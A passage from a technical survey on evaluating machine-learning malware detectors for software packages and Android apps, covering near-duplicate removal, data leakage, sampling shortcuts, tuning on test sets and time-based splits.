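| RmvDroid | 9,133 | 8,893 | 6,122 | 5,453 |

In the Drebin dataset, 128 apps with the same package name had different file hashes but identical code. Comparing code files finds almost no duplicates in RmvDroid, but comparing instructions removes a third of the dataset. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a team "removed duplicates" unless the team also describes its method.

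### From matches to a split

For source code, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Hash every package and every file in it, and record the exact copies.
2. Normalise the code and hash it again.
3. Compare the syntax trees or call graphs of the remaining samples. Read some pairs just above and just below the similarity threshold to see whether it is in a sensible place.
4. Link all the samples that match, and treat each linked group as a cluster.
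5. Put each whole cluster into training, tuning or test data.
6. Select features, calculate any normalisation and train the detector on the training data alone. Choose settings on the tuning data.

A team can keep every copy if each cluster stays within one split. It can then report recall twice, once with each package weighted equally and once with each cluster weighted equally. Per-package recall measures how much of the collected malware the detector catches, while per-cluster recall keeps one large campaign from dominating the result.

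Benign code needs checking for duplicates too. Alam and colleagues found that around half the training samples in two Android datasets were duplicates, among both benign and malicious apps. Comparing the two classes with each other also helps, because a cluster of duplicates with both labels may indicate a labelling mistake.

A sample labeled malicious that closely matches a benign one may be a real attack hidden in a copy of a legitimate package. Merging the two and keeping the benign one discards a hard, realistic test case. Two unrelated attacks on the same popular library can also look like one campaign. If the original is available, it helps to remove the legitimate code before comparing samples.

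Linking can also put items with little in common in the same cluster, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped together. Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues compared functions from malware repositories, hacking forums and the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, and linked any two projects or discussion threads that shared a function. In C and C++, 3,706 of the 4,138 linked items (89.6%) ended up in one cluster. In Python, 1,633 of 1,775 (92%) did.

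This happened even though the team had first removed functions that also occurred in a set of benign projects. The Python cluster was connected mainly through Stack Overflow, which contains a lot of ordinary helper code and which the team treated as a single item. Splitting by clusters like these would put about nine tenths of the linked projects on one side. It makes more sense to link two programs only if they share a large part of their code or a rare malicious function.

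Comparing a detector's own features can also merge apps that differ in ways the features don't capture. Liu and colleagues found an Android app about paper folding and one for a Barcelona radio station that had identical values for all 2,970 features. No antivirus engine flagged the paper-folding app, but nine of 64 flagged the radio app. Both came from the same app-building service and differed mainly in their web pages, which the features didn't cover. The flags may have been false alarms. If they were correct, no detector with those features could have told the apps apart, and deleting one as a duplicate would have hidden that limitation.

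### The PyFEX audit

In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,920 supposedly malicious PyPI packages from existing datasets, of which 2,961 remained after cleaning. They collected the packages to test PyFEXScan, their detector, which runs a Python program, forces it down both sides of each branch and gives a language model a record of what happened.

Of the packages the team removed, 112 were not malicious as Python programs. These included 53 that only printed a message, 16 that were empty and seven that told users to install a correctly named alternative. Another 22 contained executable files that the Python code never used, so they were harmless for this test, though perhaps not otherwise. The team suspects that some were harmless older versions of packages that PyPI had removed completely after one version turned out to be malicious. The dataset maintainers confirmed the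 errors.

Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset far more. For each package, the team computed a signature from the graph of its function calls and the structure of their arguments, then kept one package per signature. This reduced 10,808 packages to 2,961, an average of 3.7 packages per signature.

These figures imply that in a random 80/20 split, on average at least 73% of the test malware would have a twin in the training set. The share without a twin is largest if one signature accounts for all the extra copies and every other package is unique, and in that case it is about 27% (2,961 / 10,808).

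The true figure is probably higher, because the signatures miss some near-duplicates. A small change to an encoded payload produces a new signature, and 56% of the remaining packages use encoding. The cleaned set therefore probably contains several versions of some attacks.

Wang and colleagues then tested PyFEXScan and its rivals on the cleaned set, with an equal number of popular benign packages:

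| Detector | Method | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyFEXScan | forced execution and a language model | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| MalGuard | features from call graphs | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| EA4MP | behaviour sequences and package metadata | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Package Analysis | code scan, sandbox and a language model | 83.8% | 93.6% |
| GuardDog | rules | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Bandit4Mal | rules | 71.8% | 83.8% |
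| Package Analysis (sandbox only) | sandbox and a language model | 45.2% | 50.0% |

The table has no scores for the original 10,920 packages, so readers can't tell from it how much the rivals' performance was inflated. MalGuard's developers reported a recall of about 98%, more than eight points above its recall in the table, but the two results come from different malicious and benign samples, so the difference could have several causes.

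The original set came partly from the corpora behind MalGuard and EA4MP, and the team does not say whether it retrained these rival detectors for the comparison. If it used the developers' trained versions, their training data may have included some of the 2,961 packages, and the 89.5% figure could still be too high.

Comparing recall before and after removing duplicates doesn't show how much memorisation inflated it. GuardDog and Bandit4Mal apply fixed rules and can't memorise a corpus, yet their recall could still change when deduplication reduces a campaign of 500 packages to one. Inflation can be measured by comparing one trained detector's recall on test samples that have a duplicate in the training set with its recall on those that don't.

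PyFEXScan's own score has a different weakness. The audit began when the team ran PyFEXScan on the original set and examined the packages labelled malicious that it had called benign. This was a good way to find wrong labels, but only those that counted against PyFEXScan. If it flagged a harmless package that the dataset also labelled malicious, the team had no reason to check it, and the package would count as a success. There may be few such cases, but a fairer audit would check a random sample of all the labels.

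### Do duplicates change the results?

The direct evidence comes from compiled Android apps and seems contradictory at first. Zhao and colleagues trained a standard classifier on malware sets of equal size, with and without duplicates. In tests with random splits, duplicates usually raised the scores, but never by more than about 1.3 points. They concluded that duplicates only marginally affect supervised detection, but found a much larger effect when an algorithm grouped malware into families without labels.

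Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion after removing test apps from two existing experiments if they were identical or almost identical to a training app. Both experiments tested on apps newer than the training data. In one, a new method for keeping detectors up to date still beat its rivals overall, but sometimes by much less. With newer apps and the smallest labelling budget, its lead in F1 fell from 15.9 points to 2.6.

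Another experiment compared a random forest with a neural network that reads an app's control-flow graph. The random forest had the higher F1 in all eight test periods on the full test set, but the neural network scored higher in seven of them after the duplicates were removed.

The first test period shows how this can happen. It contained 480 malicious apps, and the published error rates imply that 388 had a twin in training and 92 did not:

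| Model | Recall with a twin (388) | Recall without a twin (92) | Recall on all 480 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 97.7% | 27.2% | 84.2% |
| Neural network | 88.7% | 59.8% | 83.1% |

The random forest was better than the neural network at recognising apps it had seen in training, but worse on the others. About 81% of the malware had a duplicate, so the random forest scored slightly higher overall. Its F1 was 91.3% on all the apps and 42.4% without the duplicates.

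The formula for inflation explains much of the disagreement. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, t was 0.81 and the gap between r_twin and r_new was 70 points, so overall recall was 57 points higher than recall on malware without a twin. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed duplicates from both the training and the test data, and recall was still between 95.7% and 99.6%, so duplicates could add at most about four points.

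Recall was so high on the deduplicated sets partly because they still contained some duplicates. The team removed apps with identical code, instructions or system calls, but the classifier received only a list of features, and different apps can have the same features. In the random-split experiments, between 5% and 27% of the malware in the sets "without duplication" still had repeated features, so the comparison was between sets with less and more duplication.

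How the teams split the data probably matters even more. After a random split, even test malware with no exact copy in the training set usually has close variants there. Testing on newer apps removes many of those variants, which makes the effect of exact copies easier to see.

Alam and colleagues also tested on newer apps, and their results support this explanation. They removed test samples that had appeared earlier, kept only the first copy of each remaining one, and tuned and trained their models again. On apps from 2019 to 2021, the average recall of one neural network fell from 65.0% to 46.3%. Its F1 had been 11 points higher than XGBoost's but was now two points lower. The effect was smaller on apps from 2012 to 2018, where F1 fell by zero to seven points.

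This confirmation is only partly independent, because the first experiment by Liu and colleagues includes the same two datasets. Some of the fall may also come from having less training data. Still, it is hard to argue that duplicates are harmless in general.

Registry malware is probably closer to the cases where duplicates matter. It contains many copies, and MalGuard's much lower recall on later packages suggests that detectors can do far worse on unfamiliar code. But none of these studies measured the effect of duplicates on source code, so its size there is unknown.

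A score that includes twins still has some meaning, because attackers do upload the same code again and a registry has to deal with every package. But a registry can catch exact copies with a list of hashes, and many near-copies with normalised hashes, so a learned detector is useful mainly for the rest. Liu and colleagues tried a system like this, which used the majority label of an app's twins in training if it had any, and the model's prediction otherwise. With this system, the neural network beat the random forest on the full set of test apps as well.

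### Tuning on the test set

Machine learning researchers usually choose a detector's settings on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. Alam and colleagues note that research on Android malware has often left out the validation set. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the test scores influenced the choice of settings.

Like leakage, uneven tuning can make a new method look better than it is. The published ranking then partly reflects which models got the most tuning. An earlier study tried XGBoost with 10 to 100 rounds of training. When Alam and colleagues allowed up to 400 and gave every model the same number of trials, XGBoost became one of the strongest models.

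In *MOLOT System Card*, Lopatkin and colleagues compared four versions of their detector on a validation set, chose the best, and then compared it with other tools on the same set. They also took their public benchmark from that set. The reported scores are therefore probably a little too high, but there were only four versions to choose from. On JavaScript packages, the final system's F1 was 93.5%, against 78.7% for the best of the other tools, and this kind of tuning is very unlikely to explain a lead that large.

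The benchmark could become a bigger problem as more people use it. It contains 200 malicious packages for each of two languages. Suppose 20 teams test detectors that all have a true recall of 90%. With 200 malicious packages, the standard error of each measured recall is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 2.1\%$$

If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, so its recall will appear to be about 94%. Real detectors tend to miss the same packages, which makes the effect smaller. This smaller effect fits the modest inflation researchers have found on image and language benchmarks.

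Near-duplicates make the problem worse. If the 200 packages came from 50 campaigns of equal size, and each detector caught or missed every campaign as a whole, the test would contain only 50 independent results and the standard error would double to 4.2%. When Lopatkin and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for individual files, they resample whole packages because files from the same package are related. Resampling whole campaigns applies the same method here, and usually gives wider and more accurate intervals.

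A team that publishes a benchmark can limit overfitting by keeping some clusters private and scoring each submitted detector on them once. Teams that use a public test set should report how many versions of their detector they tried on it, including abandoned ones.

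## Testing for shortcuts created by sampling

A corpus can be too easy even if it has no leakage. Researchers use different methods to collect malicious and benign code, so the two classes often differ in ways unrelated to what the code does. A detector can score well on that corpus by learning one of these differences, called a shortcut, instead of learning to recognise malicious behaviour. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because the same difference appears in both the training and the test data.

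### How the two classes come to differ

Malicious packages are often small, throwaway uploads, while the benign class usually consists of a registry's most downloaded packages. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, collected malicious PyPI packages and two benign groups, one popular and one random. Their totals give these averages:

| Group | Packages | Python files per package | Lines of code per package |
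| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 168 | 8 | 1,358 |
| Benign, random | 986 | 17 | 2,810 |
| Benign, popular | 1,430 | 115 | 31,647 |

The popular packages have about 23 times as much code as the malicious ones, and the random packages only about twice as much. A few huge projects probably raise the average for popular packages, but a detector that only counted lines would still distinguish popular packages from malware much more easily than it would distinguish random packages from malware.

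Popular projects also tend to have more documentation, tests, comments and file types. Programming language can be a shortcut if most of the malicious code is Python and most of the benign code is JavaScript. Where the code came from can also be a shortcut. With SBAN, for example, a detector could learn to recognise a decompiler's style.

Detectors may also use names as a shortcut. When Lopatkin and colleagues rebuilt Cerebro, they found that the model relied on file and function names instead of the behaviour of the code. They therefore removed file names, and the names of functions where execution can begin, from the input to their own detector, MOLOT. But the input may still indicate a file's rough size, because long runs of ordinary function calls are replaced with a marker for "few", "some" or "many", which partly reflects how much ordinary code the file contains. MOLOT's benign class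 is the most downloaded packages, which may differ in size from the malicious ones, so it would be worth testing whether the detector uses size as a shortcut.

Some shortcuts keep working outside the corpus. If new malicious packages lack a README more often than new benign ones do, a missing README is weak evidence of malware, at least until attackers start adding READMEs. A shortcut that exists only because the benign samples were popular packages will fail when the detector scans ordinary ones.

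### An Android classifier that reads only names

The most thorough test of this problem used compiled Android apps. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, reviewed 158 papers that proposed learned malware detectors and reran six of the tools on apps from 13 years. Only 27 of the papers had public code, and Tegegn and Rubin excluded two tools that have to run the apps and 15 that needed major re-engineering to work. From the remaining ten, they picked two tools that use lists of features such as permissions (Drebin and RevealDroid), two that use call graphs (MamaDroid and MalScan) and two that read raw code (InterpretDL and DetectBERT).

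Their main collection has 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, and they tried to remove known biases from it. Both classes came from Google Play, with equal numbers in each year and only the latest version of each app. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus engines flagged it in January 2025, and as benign if none did. These thresholds make the labels more reliable but exclude ambiguous apps that may be hard to classify. Each experiment trained the tools on two years of apps and tested them on the next two.

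The tools' average F1 ranged from 65.1%, when they were trained on 2011–2012 data and tested on 2013–2014 data, to 93.5%, when they were trained on 2019–2020 data and tested on 2021–2022 data. Half of each test set was malware, and F1 was lower with a more realistic proportion. The choice of tool mattered less than the period, with an average standard deviation of 4.6 points between tools in the same period. Every tool beat the others on some measure in at least one period, so results from a single period are weak evidence of which tool is best.

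The tools also made many of the same mistakes. In one of the hardest periods, 72.9% of the apps that Drebin or RevealDroid misclassified were misclassified by both. This suggests that the difficulty came mostly from the data.

Tegegn and Rubin then built a deliberately naive classifier. The code inside an Android app is organised into packages with names such as `App.OrderBuzz`. The classifier checks which of the 1,000 most informative package names occur in an app and passes the result to a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier. Although it has no information about what the code does, its average F1 was only about five points below that of Drebin, the best tool overall. In the experiment that trained on apps from 2018 and 2019, it beat all six tools.

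The naive classifier's success doesn't prove that the six tools rely on names. Names also carry some information, because they can identify a shared library or a developer. Two malicious apps built from the same kit may have different titles, remain after duplicates are removed and still share internal names. Such pairs probably explain some of that success. But if a classifier that uses only names does almost as well as the best tool, a high F1 on this data is weak evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour.

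A second experiment isolates the effect of where the apps come from. VirusShare, a malware repository, has no benign apps, so Tegegn and Rubin combined its malware with benign apps from the first collection. They tried to separate the two classes by app size alone and measured the average precision (PR AUC). With equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, a random ranking scores about 50%.

| | Both classes from one source | Classes from two sources |
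| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of benign apps | 17.3 MB | 17.5 MB |
| Average size of malicious apps | 14.3 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Average precision using size alone | 51.6% | 72.3% |

App size was almost useless on average when both classes came from one source. Its average precision still varied by period, from 44.1% to 62.0%, because malicious apps were larger than benign ones in the early years and mostly smaller later.

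The tools did better with two sources as well. Over the eight periods that both collections cover, their average recall was 74.6% with one source and 85.0% with two. Between the first and second test years, their recall fell by an average of 12.9 points with one source but only 2.2 points with two. A difference in source can last for years, so testing on newer code does not remove a shortcut based on it, and the shortcut can make a detector look as if it ages well.

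### What SAP's features measure

The best evidence for source code comes from SAP, the npm detector that mostly counts file extensions. In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023) started with 2,071 malicious npm packages. They removed old versions, repeats from the same campaign and packages with identical features, which left 102, so duplicates are unlikely to explain much of SAP's score. The benign class was 918 popular packages.

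The original version has 141 features, one more than the version in the npm benchmark. Of these, 91 each count the files with a particular extension. The team chose extensions that occur in malicious packages because an attacker may put the harmful code in a binary or a shell script. But large projects have more files of most kinds, so these counts also measure project size.

Guo and colleagues found that two of SAP's supposed signs of malware were higher in benign packages than in malicious ones: the number of dangerous tokens, such as shell commands, and the number of strings in Base64, an encoding that attackers use to hide code. Package size probably explains this, because both features are raw counts and popular packages tend to contain more code. A decision tree can still use these features, but it may treat higher counts as evidence that a package is safe. Dividing the counts by lines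 of code would reduce the problem.

The number of Markdown files in a package was one of the most influential features in the npm model. READMEs are usually written in Markdown. When Ladisa and colleagues scanned new npm packages for ten days, 25% of the malware they caught had a Markdown file, compared with 82% of the packages the model labeled benign. That comparison is partly circular because the model used the count to classify the packages.

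The live scan also shows how much the benign class can matter. In cross-validation, where each part of the corpus takes a turn as the test set, the XGBoost version had a precision of 96.5% and a recall of 75.5%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.3%. In the live scan, it found 38 malicious packages and raised 1,229 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 10.5%. Most of the false alarms were tiny packages that did almost nothing, often just a `package.json` file. People publish such packages to reserve a name or test the upload process.

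Precision in the scan was only 3%, partly because malware is rare among new uploads. But if the false positive rate had stayed at 0.3%, there would have been about 35 false alarms and precision would have been about 52%. The rate instead rose to 10.5%, and the small packages probably explain only part of that rise. The results from Guo and colleagues imply that the XGBoost version had a false positive rate of 4.3% on the 7,288 popular packages in the npm benchmark, so the original estimate was too low even for popular packages. The further rise from 4.3% to 10.5% is what you would expect if the model treats small, undocumented packages as suspicious.

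### Training on popular packages and testing on typical ones

Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages*. They trained a detector on 5,193 popular packages and 138 malicious ones, then tested it on 397 randomly chosen "typical" packages and 143 new malicious ones. If the detector had only learned to recognise popular packages, it should have flagged many of the typical ones.

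The detector flagged none of the 397 benign packages. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry about sampling shortcuts, though with a sample of this size the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Recall fell from 83% in cross-validation (115 of 138 malicious packages) to 73% on the new malicious packages (105 of 143). The paper gives the second figure as 87% because it averages the recall on malware with the 100% of benign packages classified correctly.

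The detector still appears to have relied on how well-maintained a package looked. Its features included whether a package had a valid homepage (73% of benign packages and 20% of malicious ones did), a valid author email (87% and 46%), and an inconsistently stated licence (1% and at least 66%). The three popular packages that it wrongly flagged lacked some of this information.

The 38 malicious packages the detector missed were clones of popular packages. Samaana and colleagues think some contained too little malicious code for it to detect. A clone may also copy the original's homepage and licence, which would make it look well-maintained. If so, the shortcut caused the detector to miss malware, and testing only for false alarms would not have revealed the shortcut.

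### When popular packages are the right benign class

Guo and colleagues give three reasons for using popular packages. They are unlikely to contain undiscovered malware, they are what developers actually install, and they trigger more false alarms than random packages, so the measured precision should be conservative. The last reason has good support for detectors based on rules. Vu and colleagues ran three scanners on every Python file and counted the packages with at least one alert:

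| Scanner | Malicious | Popular | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI's own malware checks | 85.7% | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | 85.1% | 96.6% | 77.2% |
| Bandit4Mal | 90.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

All three scanners flagged popular packages more often than they flagged malware. A scanner that flags a package whenever any rule matches has more chances to flag a large one.

But Vu and colleagues also warn that popular packages may be unusually easy to classify as benign because they are better engineered than most. I think both claims can be true, but for different detectors.

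A rule-based scanner raises more false alarms on large packages because they contain more suspicious lines, while a learned detector may raise more on small ones if it has associated size and documentation with benign code. When Gao and colleagues ran MalGuard on 64,348 new PyPI uploads, 25 of its 31 false alarms were test demos that made harmless use of functions for web requests or shell commands. But 31 false alarms is very few for a scan of that size, so using popular packages as the benign training class doesn't always cause a serious problem.

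Labels for randomly sampled packages are less certain, but the likely error is small. Vu and colleagues assumed that 2,000 of PyPI's 400,000 packages were undetected malware. Their random sample of 986 would then contain about five malicious packages, with less than a 2% chance of more than ten. An error of up to about 1% hardly matters for a scanner that flags 15% of benign packages, but it matters so much for one that flags 0.1% that someone should read every flagged package before counting it as a false alarm.

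The right test set depends on what the detector is for. Popular packages work well for a company that screens updates to well-known libraries. A registry that scans new uploads needs to test on recent uploads, including tiny ones. For training, popular packages provide clean labels, but adding ordinary packages makes size and documentation less useful as shortcuts.

A general-purpose detector needs benign packages from several groups. MalwareBench, the dataset behind *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024), has 10,691 packages with no known malicious code, including popular, new and randomly selected ones. The false positive rate is best reported separately for each group, since the overall rate depends on the proportion of packages from each.

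### Baselines that ignore behaviour

The easiest test for shortcuts is to see how well a single feature separates malware from benign packages. Candidates include the number of files, lines of code, share of comments, programming language and presence of a README. For size, this means ranking the test packages by size and calculating the AUROC. If malware is mostly of medium size, a ranking won't reveal the pattern, so a small decision tree is also worth trying.

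The next step is to train a classifier on all the metadata and file counts but none of the code. Samaana and colleagues came close to this when they removed the text of suspicious lines from their detector's input. The reduced版 detector still found 55% of the malware with 89% precision, while the full version found 82% with 96% precision. The reduced version kept a few code features, such as long strings, so a true metadata baseline might do worse.

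A strong baseline doesn't prove that the detector uses the same feature, but it does mean that a high score on the corpus is weak evidence of anything more. To find out more, divide the packages into size bands and compare malicious and benign packages within each band. Let w be the share of malicious–benign pairs in which both packages are in the same band. Then

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

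where A is the overall AUROC and the other two terms are the AUROC for pairs in the same band and in different bands. Suppose only 10% of pairs are in the same band, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on these and 0.99 on the rest. The overall AUROC is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.96, which hides how poorly the detector does once size is no help.

### Matched benign samples

If few pairs fall in the same band, the corpus needs better benign samples. A good benign match for each malicious package is similar in size, language, date and source, and does a similar job. For example, a login library matches a package that steals passwords, and a tool that downloads a binary during installation matches a malicious install script. Test demos and name reservations are useful matches for tiny malicious packages.

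Harmless files inside malicious packages can also serve as controls if someone has labelled the individual files. They come from the same source as the malicious code and often from the same author.

Matching too closely can remove the difference in behaviour that the detector should find, as it would if the benign packages also had to send private data to unfamiliar servers. A matched set also contains a much larger share of difficult benign packages than a registry does, so the detector's false positive rate on it does not estimate the rate in real use. Researchers should report how many malicious packages had no good match, because leaving them out changes the malicious class too.

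### Removing comments and names

Another test is to delete comments and READMEs and replace the names that authors chose for files, functions and variables. The names of built-in functions and libraries should stay, since they show what the code does. Both classes need the same edits, or the edits themselves become a shortcut.

It helps to run the test twice, first with the existing detector and then with one retrained on the edited code. The existing detector may do worse only because the edited code differs from its training data. If the retrained detector also does much worse, the deleted text probably carried a lot of the information that separated the classes. If it does just as well, the remaining code contained enough evidence to separate them, but that evidence could be another shortcut.

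### Shuffling the labels

In a shuffled-label test, researchers assign the labels at random, then train and test the detector as usual. The detector's AUROC should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher score suggests a fault in the experiment. On its own, this test cannot detect a sampling shortcut, because shuffling breaks the link between size and label along with the links between the label and every other feature.

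Two variations are more informative:

- **Shuffle by cluster.** Give every member of a cluster of near-duplicates the same random label. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, the detector is probably recognising copies of its training samples.
- **Shuffle within size bands.** Exchange labels only between packages of similar size, before splitting the data. This preserves the link between size and label but breaks the link with behaviour. The resulting AUROC shows roughly how well the detector can do from size alone.

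Both need many repetitions, since a single shuffle can give a high or low score by chance.

### Feature attribution and its limits

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a verdict. Permutation importance, which Samaana and colleagues used, shuffles the values of one feature among the samples and measures how far the score falls. It can badly underestimate a shortcut that several features share. If a detector uses 91 file counts, shuffling one may change almost nothing because the other 90 still correlate with the package's size. Shuffling all 91 at once gives a better estimate of the shortcut's importance.

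Integrated gradients is a common attribution method for neural networks. It moves in small steps from an empty input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, applied it to two networks that read the raw bytes of compiled Windows programs. Slack bytes, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections of a program, received 26% of the attribution on benign programs in one network and 41% in the other, compared with 9% and 11% on malicious programs. The section containing the code received about half.

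The networks therefore seem to use empty space as a sign that a program is benign, but the exact shares are uncertain. The test used only 420 programs, and all the benign ones came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so the pattern may partly reflect how Microsoft compiles its software. One network reads only the first megabyte of a program and the other only the first 100 kilobytes. Larger sections also tend to receive more of the total.

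Attribution is also hard to interpret when it highlights a plausible feature. A detector may rely on an install script because of what the script does, or only because few popular packages in the corpus have one. To tell which, a tester can replace the malicious command with a harmless one, keep the install script, and check whether the score falls.

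## Splitting the data by time

In real use, a detector always has to classify code newer than its training data. A random split hides this, because it puts some of the newest samples in the training set and some of the oldest in the test set. A temporal split avoids the problem by training only on samples older than every test sample.

### The TESSERACT constraints

The usual rules for a temporal split come from TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors that first appeared in 2019 and that Kan and colleagues later extended. It has three constraints:

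- Every training sample predates every test sample. If t is a sample's date, then $t_i < t_j$ for each training sample i and test sample j.
- In each test period, the benign and malicious samples come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can separate the classes by age, for example by checking for library functions that only the newer class could have used.
- The share of malware in the test data is close to its share in real use. The share in the training data can differ.

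In the 2019 experiments that Kan and colleagues built on, the researchers trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They estimated that about 10% of real apps were malicious. They then broke the constraints on purpose, which gave these F1 scores:

| Test | Drebin, 10% malware | MamaDroid, 10% malware | MamaDroid, 90% malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
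| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Both time constraints met | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, Drebin's F1 fell by a third under the temporal split, and MamaDroid's fell by more than half. With 90% malware, MamaDroid's F1 was 0.96, with no apparent decline over time. A detector that flagged every app in that test would have had an F1 of 0.95, so MamaDroid's score is almost no evidence of how well it recognises new malware.

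Mismatched dates can lower a score as well as raise it. When Kan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, Drebin's F1 was 0.30 with mismatched dates and 0.47 with matched ones. It is safer to assume that the second constraint, which requires matched dates, removes an error that is unpredictable in direction.

The constraint on the malware share is hard to meet for package registries, where malware is so rare that a realistic test set would need very many benign packages. A reasonable substitute is to report recall and the false positive rate for each period, because readers can then calculate precision for whatever share of malware they expect.

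The Android figures are also a poor guide to how fast other detectors age. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files. *AsmRAG* (2026), a study of compiled Windows programs, split its test data into four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024. A standard classifier's F1 fell only from 0.948 to 0.905.

### Area under time

TESSERACT summarises a series of test periods with a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f₁ to f_N are a detector's scores in N successive periods of equal length, then

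$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

This is the average height of the line that joins the scores on a graph. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.875, 0.725 and 0.625, so

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{0.875 + 0.725 + 0.625}{3} \approx 0.74$$

The ordinary mean is 0.75. AUT is slightly lower because it gives the first and last periods half as much weight as the others.

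The same formula works for recall, AUROC or any other score. Using it for both recall and AUROC can help show what has gone wrong. If recall at a fixed threshold falls while AUROC holds steady, the detector still ranks packages well and may only need a new threshold. If AUROC falls too, the ranking has become worse.

AUT says nothing about the order of the scores. A detector that went from 0.60 up to 0.95 would also have an AUT of 0.74, though most people would rather have that one today. In the larger Android dataset, Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin, which uses the same features, had AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49 over four years. Year by year, they differed more:

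| Detector | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The 2019 study covered only two years of test data and found that the neural network degraded less over time. Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after seeing the longer series. A plot of results for every period is therefore more informative than the AUT, and the choice of periods can determine which detector performs better. Tegegn and Rubin reached much the same conclusion after testing six Android tools over a series of time windows.

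### Which date to use

A program can have several dates, and they may be years apart:

| Date | Useful for | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | tracing how malware changes | often unknown, and authors can falsify it |
| Published | simulating a scanner that checks new uploads | old code can look new |
| Forked | finding out when a copy appeared | the original may be much older |
| Discovered | working out which labels a team had at the time | can come long after publication |

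For registry packages in the test set, the publication date is usually the right date to use, because a scanner first receives a package when someone uploads it. The npm registry keeps many of these dates even after it removes the packages. Guo and colleagues recovered them for 6,149 of their 6,420 malicious package versions.

Sorting the test set by discovery date can make a detector look as if it stays accurate over time. A package from 2021 that went unnoticed until 2023 would count as 2023 malware, even though it may closely resemble the training data. GitHub projects have a similar problem when people upload old code, which may explain the odd peak in MASCOT's data for 2016.

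Whichever date a team uses, it helps to check it against another source. The 2019 study took each app's date from its code file. In a sample of about 25,000 apps, these dates always matched the dates on which VirusTotal first saw the apps. The study also recommends discarding impossible dates and looking for programs that use features released after their supposed date.

Some corpora have no usable dates. Le points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, no matter how researchers split it, and advises choosing a dataset for its time coverage before designing the test.

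### Labels that arrive late

The first TESSERACT constraint applies to the dates of samples but not to the dates of their labels. Suppose an attacker published a package in March 2022 and nobody reported it until September. A team that simulates training a detector in July 2022 shouldn't use the malicious label, because nobody had it yet. If the team splits the data only by publication date, the detector will train on that label anyway.

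To avoid this, a team can record when each malicious package was published and when it was discovered, and add it to the training set as malicious only if both dates fall before the cut-off. The strictest simulation would keep the March package in the training set as benign, since a real team would have made that mistake in July.

Developers usually wait before labeling code benign, which reduces the chance of mislabeling malware. Lopatkin and colleagues apply a two-month quarantine to new releases of popular packages. Gao and colleagues require a package to have been on PyPI for more than 90 days and to have more than 1,000 downloads. For compiled Android apps, a 2019 study cites evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Waiting makes the labels more reliable, but the newest benign code in the training set is then a few months old.

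The test set needs a waiting period too. A team that tests a detector on last month's uploads will label any undiscovered malware as benign. It will then count flagging that malware as a false positive and missing it as a correct result.

### Running the test

With dates and labels in place, a temporal test can go as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date and train on the period before it, using only labels that people had by then.
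2. Choose the features, settings and threshold on the last part of that period. Kan and colleagues used the final four months of their training data for tuning.
3. Divide the later samples into successive periods of equal length.
4. Calculate recall, the false positive rate and AUROC for each period separately, and plot them.
5. Repeat with other cut-off dates, in case the first one happened to fall just before an unusual campaign.
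6. Run the test again, but retrain the detector after each period with the labels available by then.

Shorter periods show changes sooner but give noisier results. The 2019 researchers kept at least 1,000 apps in each period as a rule of thumb, which let them test by month. The npm benchmark has 1,704 malicious versions from 2023, or about 142 a month. At a true recall of 60%, the standard error would be about 4.1 percentage points for a month and 2.4 for a quarter. Large campaigns make the real uncertainty greater.

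Cumulative scores, which combine every period so far, give a smoother line but hide recent changes. A detector that worked well for three years and then failed would still have a good cumulative score for some time.

### PyPI detectors after 2022

Gao and colleagues ran one of the few temporal tests on source code. They trained several detectors on PyPI packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on packages from 2023 and 2024. The benign packages came from the same years as the malicious ones, so the experiment meets the first two TESSERACT constraints. It does not meet the constraint on the share of malware, because it used equal numbers of benign and malicious packages.

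They report precision and recall. Because the classes are the same size, the false positive rate is recall × (1/precision − 1), which gives these results:

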